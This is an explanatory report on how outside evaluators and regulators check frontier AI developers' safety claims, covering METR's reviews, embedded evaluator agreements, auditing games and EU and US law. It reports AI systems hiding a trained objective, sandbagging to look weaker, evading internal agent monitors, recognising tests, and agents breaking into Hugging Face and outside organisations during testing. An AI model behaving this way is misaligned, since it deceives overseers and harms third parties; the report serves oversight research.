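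An overseer should record both whether the conclusion is true, given everything anyone knows, and whether the developer's document would justify it to someone with no other evidence. METR's summary tables help by rating the reasoning and the information separately from METR's agreement with each claim. An overseer who adopts these tables should also grade each fault by how much it weakens the document, even when other evidence supports the conclusion.

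If the conclusion is true, the model can stay in use. Even then, if the document doesn't show that the conclusion is true, the overseer has a reason to send it back and to distrust the next one that uses the same method. The February report didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. If Anthropic had defended that model with the same survey, the months of experience with Opus 4.6 would have done little to make up for the survey's faults.

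A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of Opus 4.6 would have had the report and perhaps some outside tests, but not the months of public experience with the model that followed its release. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

A lack of incidents is also better evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's whole job, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. A hidden tendency to sabotage might not show up in ordinary use. In its March reviews, which were about sabotage, METR nevertheless relied on weeks of public use without a major incident, and wrote that it would have been less confident without that evidence. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case made a cruder version of this argument when they assumed that 30 years of flying had shown the aircraft was safe.

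### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in August 2026 and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and kept automated research at "low", though with less conviction. By then, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. The report also addressed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research without taking it over, which METR had found missing in May.

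In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

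The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate, since 1.97 is 1.5% below two. But it sounded much more certain than the private text. Someone whose best estimate is 1.95, and who suspects that this is a little high, might put the chance of a true doubling at 35% or 40%, while a reader told "not yet" would assume the chance was close to zero.

The difference is relevant to METR's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small. An error of a few per cent in the estimated speed-up would hardly change an estimate of catastrophic risk, but it could change whether Anthropic's policy required more precautions. Overseers should check a developer's wording most carefully when a result falls just short of a threshold.

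Some people at METR went further than "plausible". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Cotra was also relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate estimate of the speed-up that used later evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted (see "Reaching a verdict when evidence is withheld"). METR's verdict on the August report covered the models that existed on July 15 and was published sixteen weeks later, on November 5.

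A reviewer who has both the public and the private version of a report can compare them and mark every sentence where the public one is more confident. The overseer can ask for the results of this comparison even if it can't see the private version. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to withhold details of how it trains its models, but writing "roughly two" would not have disclosed any of those details.

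### The company's internal reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding fault with the company's safety arguments, also reviewed the pilot report. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, did the review, and Anthropic published it alongside METR's. The team also reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, and METR read a draft both times. For the section on automated research, Anthropic again gave METR an internal review.

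Internal reviewers know the company, so they can notice when a safety case omits an experiment they remember someone running, and they can get documents without negotiating for them. Their draft also gives the outside reviewer a list of doubts from people who have seen how the company works. OpenAI's dissent reports could do the same if outside evaluators could read them. But internal reviewers work for the developer and may share its assumptions.

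METR contributed things that an internal team could not, or at least had not. It had its own measurements of what the models could do and how often they cheated. It could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, a judgment that would mean little from an Anthropic employee. It also asked how Anthropic had trained the models' written reasoning, which exposed the mistake in the company's answer. For the pilot, METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

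An overseer should ask for the original draft of the internal review. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR both the complete draft and the version it had edited for publication. A good place to start is any serious objection in the draft that the developer did not respond to in its report.

### If the developer is not honest

These reviews depended on Anthropic's good faith. When METR announced the 2025 review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of the claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process.

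METR tried to check some of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, so that any differences would show. Anthropic appealed for volunteers and also let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's. The method is good, but an overseer can't learn much about a whole company from one interview. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model. Those estimates mattered because part of the argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

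Jurkovic and colleagues did the lightest review in the series and had to take even more on trust. They had only the internal version of the August report for their review of the section on misalignment. A reviewer with only that version can find contradictions and weak arguments, and can see whether the public version is worded more confidently, but can't tell whether the underlying facts are right. The miscounted survey answer, for example, was discovered only through correspondence.

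A dishonest developer could exploit each of these limits by choosing which employees volunteer, sending summaries in place of records, or answering only the questions it likes. An overseer with legal powers could choose the interviewees itself and put the same question to several people before they could compare answers. It could also pick a few claims at random and demand the original data for each. An overseer without such powers can at least record which facts the reviewer checked and which rest on the developer's word. The section "How much access a reviewer needs" covers what changes when the evaluators work inside the company.

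Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic could veto its reviews. Anthropic did not veto the reviews of Opus 4.6 or automated research, though METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 reviews to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. By November, METR reported that Anthropic had only a right to redact non-public information, not a veto. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, a problem discussed in "Audits the vendor pays for, and who should choose the auditor".

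## How much access a reviewer needs

METR discovered the miscounted survey answer only because it could write to Anthropic and ask. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. An embedded evaluator can notice problems that are never written down, but the terms the company grants determine which ones.

### What each kind of access can reveal

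If a reviewer were checking the pharmacy assistant, each kind of access could expose a different fault.

| What the reviewer can use | A fault it could reveal | A fault it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer multiplied two failure rates that are related | An earlier round of tests that went badly |
| Black-box access (questions in, answers out) | Misspelt drug names produce dangerous answers | Bad advice that appears only in rare circumstances |
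| White-box access (weights and internal activity) | The assistant recognises the pharmacists' questions as a test | A channel where the filter is switched off |
| Training data and company records | The assistant trained on the test questions | A problem that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | An engineer remembers a test that the report omits | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |
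| Employee-like presence | Staff routinely dismiss the filter's alerts | Trouble in a part of the company the reviewer never visits |

Black-box access is easy to arrange and often enough to check a claim about what customers will encounter, but it is poor at detecting rare behaviour. If the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who tries 1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The company's records of a million real conversations would contain about 100 cases, although someone would still have to recognise them.

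A model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering, can show whether the model suspected it was being tested or considered breaking a rule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read this reasoning. METR could therefore learn about models the public could not yet use, which matters if the danger comes from agents working inside the company.

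A developer can grant a high level of access without granting the lower ones, although people often describe the levels as rungs on a ladder. A reviewer might interview engineers without seeing the model's weights, or study the weights for months without learning how the company uses the model. Anthropic's bioweapons filters were missing from a channel for contractors, and access to the weights would not have helped a reviewer discover this. An overseer should therefore start with the claim it wants to check and ask what evidence would show the claim to be false. To check that a filter was on in every channel, for example, it would need configuration records.

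### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. The level doesn't measure how safe the system is, since an unsafe system could receive a very thorough audit.

At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the most advanced practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

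AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, according to the same paper. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, so they have little reason to understate what auditors can do. An overseer should assume that no audit available in 2026 can rule out deliberate deception by the developer, even if the evaluators work in the developer's offices.

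Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Barrett and colleagues made a similar complaint about DeepMind, which had tested its language model but not the memory, permissions and monitors around it. More access to the model would not correct this kind of error, because the auditor would need to see the surrounding systems. Brundage and colleagues' list of what auditors may need includes records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions.

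### The auditing game

Nobody has run a proper trial in which reviewers receive different access to the same developer. The nearest thing is a game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). The organisers, mostly researchers at Anthropic, gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to investigate it.

The secret aim concerned reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing the graders' supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well with its graders. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

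The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the aim. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the aim, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can often recognise.

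This result is weaker evidence that access helps than it looks. Even if access made no difference, and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams' members also had different skills. Because all three successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two an overseer should ask for.

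The training data may also have made the game too easy. It included documents that described the graders' quirks in plain English, so a team could find something close to the answer by searching for the right words. A real developer that had accidentally taught its model a bad aim would be unlikely to have such documents. The game also did not include a model without a secret aim, so it could not measure how often a team with full access would report one that did not exist.

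### Later games

A larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026), supports the worry about the documents. It contains 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties and excessive deference to users. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and it caught those that had learned their behaviour from invented documents more easily than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

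The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. But some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, which suggests that using them well is a separate skill. A human expert might get more out of the same tools. Still, *AuditBench* gives an overseer reason to ask how an evaluator used its white-box access before giving the evaluator extra credit for having it.

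Sandbagging is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a project led by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the sandbagging ones. A sandbagging model could defeat black-box tests by convincingly imitating a weaker model. Methods based on internal activity looked more promising but also had weaknesses.

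The second team had more success with retraining. When it trained the sandbagging models on even one correct demonstration of a task, they recovered their full performance. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. For an overseer worried about dangerous abilities, though, it may not matter much whether the model was hiding an ability or needed help to show it. To run this test, a reviewer needs permission to change a copy of the model, which a developer could refuse even if it let the reviewer inspect the weights.

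### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if others did not. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR this access.

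Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, subject to some redactions (see "Reaching a verdict when evidence is withheld").

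Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Amodei promised ongoing access, so METR can follow a problem from one model to the next. But a month before the terms appeared, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October announcement does not really answer this. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners. Anthropic would probably lose public trust if it did so, particularly as it has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Even so, a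 reviewer who knows that the company can end the arrangement may hesitate to pursue an awkward question.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

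Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some staff | Four months |
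| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |
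| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Findings published as the work progresses |

Apollo will assess four claims, and its plan matches them to evidence more clearly than most published plans do. It needs checkpoints to assess the first claim, that training did not encourage models to undermine human control. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training, and a reviewer who has several can find out when a behaviour first appeared. To assess the second claim, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, Apollo needs to use the models. The third claim is that no model has tried this while working inside OpenAI, which only internal records could show. The fourth is that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt, so Apollo has to examine the monitors.

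Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well improve OpenAI's models, but an overseer should not count it as a second opinion on whether they are safe.

OpenAI has more control over the scope of the review than Anthropic appears to have. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee that oversees safety.

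The pilots with Apollo and Transluce run for fixed periods, so OpenAI can end the arrangements by not agreeing to new ones. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access for a more complete assessment in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

Transluce will see selected tests, and the selection could bias its findings. Suppose OpenAI has 20 alignment tests, five of them have serious faults, and Transluce sees ten. A random ten would include at least one faulty test more than 98% of the time, but OpenAI could pick ten that include none. Transluce could guard against this by asking for a list of all the tests and choosing some at random.

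Under one of the terms, Transluce will publish what it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed and how any refusal affected its conclusions, so readers will know which evidence it was refused. Apollo can also describe the conditions and limits of its work. Any overseer who relies on an embedded evaluator should ask for a list like Transluce's, because it takes little time to read and gives more information about the assessment than the word "embedded" does.

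### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

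Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

The requirement for confirmation has some merit. An employee can be wrong about what another team did, as Anthropic was when it first told METR how it had trained its models' reasoning. A formal answer also commits the company to a position. The restriction on who may talk is harder to defend, because it may keep away the people most worth talking to. An engineer who thinks a test result is misleading may not want managers to know who raised the matter, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI before it can hear the details.

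OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

That description could be accurate and still fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, which seems fair. For a question such as whether one training run taught a model to deceive, METR's samples from that run could be better evidence than six months spent in the office. Narrow access is least useful for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the scope, and finding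 those was a large part of the argument for embedding people.

### What an embedded evaluator might catch

The case for embedding evaluators rests partly on the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this failure, because it arose much earlier in development.

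Apollo argues that late testing falls short because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by corrupting its successor's training. It adds that many risks depend on how the company behaves, including whether its monitors cover every place where models run and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo also argues that models may recognise a test. Records of their real work are therefore more valuable, because those records show what the models did outside tests.

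OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. But assessors can't tell from a checkpoint whether the company's monitors work.

A short exercise at OpenAI provides better evidence for Apollo's argument. Two outside researchers with deep access, one of them from METR, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. Testing a finished model would not have revealed the missing monitoring.

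An embedded evaluator would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access and did not prevent it. An evaluator would have had to be looking at that test at the right time, or to have noticed weeks earlier that the environment was poorly sealed. Apollo wrote its argument seven weeks before announcing its own place inside OpenAI, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its narrower claim, that late testing could not have caught the failure, is still correct.

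### Access without agreed methods

Brookings, a Washington think tank, stated a different objection in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) and asked how to make sure the results of this access are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

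Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims when the risk is that people lose control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds most of the companies' claims too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to spend less effort checking these claims and more forming their own hypotheses and gathering evidence about them, as scientists do.

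METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic supports this. The team saw a great deal of private evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. They had the same evidence, so their uncertainty was about what it meant rather than what Anthropic had withheld from METR.

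But this objection applies much more to some claims than to others. An evaluator can use records, without any new science, to establish whether a filter was on, how many employees answered a survey or whether a monitor covered a training run. Several of the faults found so far have concerned facts like these. Even an evaluator who reads every transcript in the company, however, may have to rely on judgement to decide whether a model has dangerous aims. An overseer can ask embedded evaluators to report the facts they checked separately from the judgements they reached, and should place much more confidence in the facts.

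### What access costs the developer

Developers worry most about leaks, because each additional organisation that holds their training methods or detailed test results gives thieves another target.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group got any sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

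Working on the developer's premises and laptops reduces this risk because the evidence can stay on the developer's systems. But the developer controls those laptops, so it could in principle see which files the evaluator opened and prepare its answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which could bring back the problem that access was supposed to solve.

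Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. This is good evidence that AI developers can give outside reviewers access too. But a theft could do more harm in their case, because stolen model weights could let someone else run the model without its safeguards, while stolen accounts can embarrass a company. Evaluators can often do their work without taking away a copy of the weights.

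Staff time is a smaller burden. If six evaluators each need two hours a week with a researcher, that takes 12 hours of staff time, about a third of one person's working week. Finding records, approving access and checking drafts would add to that. OpenAI is also paying for Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace. A company the size of OpenAI can easily provide all of this, but the experts an evaluator most wants to question are often the ones trying to finish the next model, and they will be busiest just before a release. A small company selling a pharmacy assistant might have only one such expert. Its customers could more reasonably ask for a test version, a random sample of real conversations and an hour with that expert.

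## What the law lets an overseer demand

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, and the companies set the terms. A law can take away some of that choice by requiring a developer to hand over documents, open its model to testing, let outsiders evaluate it or submit to an audit. As of December 2026, the European Union can demand documents and access to models. California can demand documents, and New York will be able to from January 2027. Illinois has passed a law that requires annual audits.

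A business that only buys an AI product gets little from these laws. The pharmacy chain would have to write its demands into its contract, because few rules cover individual products the way New York City's audit law covers hiring software (see "Audits the vendor pays for, and who should choose the auditor").

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them fail. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious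 incidents.

The Commission can enforce these duties in stages. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

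These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request.

The biggest difference from METR's reviews is the penalty for a bad answer. When Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about its training, METR could only ask again and publish what it learned. The same mistake in a reply to the Commission could lead to a fine. That risk gives a company a reason to check with the staff who know the answer, but also a reason to have lawyers write the reply and volunteer nothing, so the overseer has to ask precise questions.

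### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The Act leaves open how a developer should test its model. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

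Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each new model, a Model Report. The report describes the tests and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, so it is close to a safety case. The public may see only a summary.

The developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a new model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The developer has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk. A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify, because the company built it to score higher.

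The second exception could excuse a flagship model. It applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some such exception is probably necessary while so few organisations can do the work. But the developer judges who is qualified, and an evaluator might turn down a job because the developer offered too little time or access. An overseer who sees this exception in a Model Report should ask who applied and what terms the developer offered them.

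### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in it. A developer that learns to build an equally capable model with fewer operations than the threshold could release it without this report.

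The state also gets information that the public does not. Developers regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They can remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe what kind of material they removed, justify the removal and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. It does not allow the state to test a model or send in an evaluator. A broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required annual independent audits and let the state's attorney general demand the full reports. Under SB 53, an official who doubts a developer's summary has to rely on whistleblowers or a lawsuit.

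The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

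In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks by January 1, 2028. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". They may not take on a client if a financial or other interest would impair their independence, and the agency can remove those who break the rules.

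A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Checking whether a developer follows its own framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires developers to do so, but METR's reviews of whether Anthropic's models are dangerous might not. Until 2029, a buyer in California who receives an "AI audit" has no state register for looking up the auditor.

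Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

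*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

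This is a sensible design, and the third layer covers something SB 53 leaves out. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract, and not receive their first findings until several models later.

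A separate federal scheme covers the period before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their models. The order does not require government approval for release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August the White House said it would not publish the framework for vetting the models, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the vetting is, so a developer's statement that its model was vetted should carry little weight.

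| Regime | Who writes the evidence | Who may check it | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints, including by testing the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | Published July 2025; voluntary |
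| California SB 53 | Developer | The public reads the framework and release reports; a state office receives risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations the state selects | State agency and legislature receive annual reports | None for developers | Agency must act by January 1, 2028 |
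| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | State agency can investigate the auditor | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | Registry due by January 1, 2029 |
| White House Accord | Developer | Auditor the developer hires, and its own board | None | Signed September 29, 2026; auditors hired by December 31 |

### What the powers have produced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered cybersecurity,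 safety and copyright.

The Commission then focused on the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

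In November it sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about the number of incidents is particularly useful because a company that discloses two incidents may have had more.

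On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced any model evaluation, restriction or fine. It also had not published the replies it obtained under its new powers, so outsiders could not yet judge what it had learned from them.

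Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews framed the question as whether the Act applies to a model that escapes its testing environment (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Under the Code of Practice, however, developers must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. If the narrow reading of the Act prevails, the EU's inspectors will have the least power over the period when Apollo Research says the most worrying failures begin.

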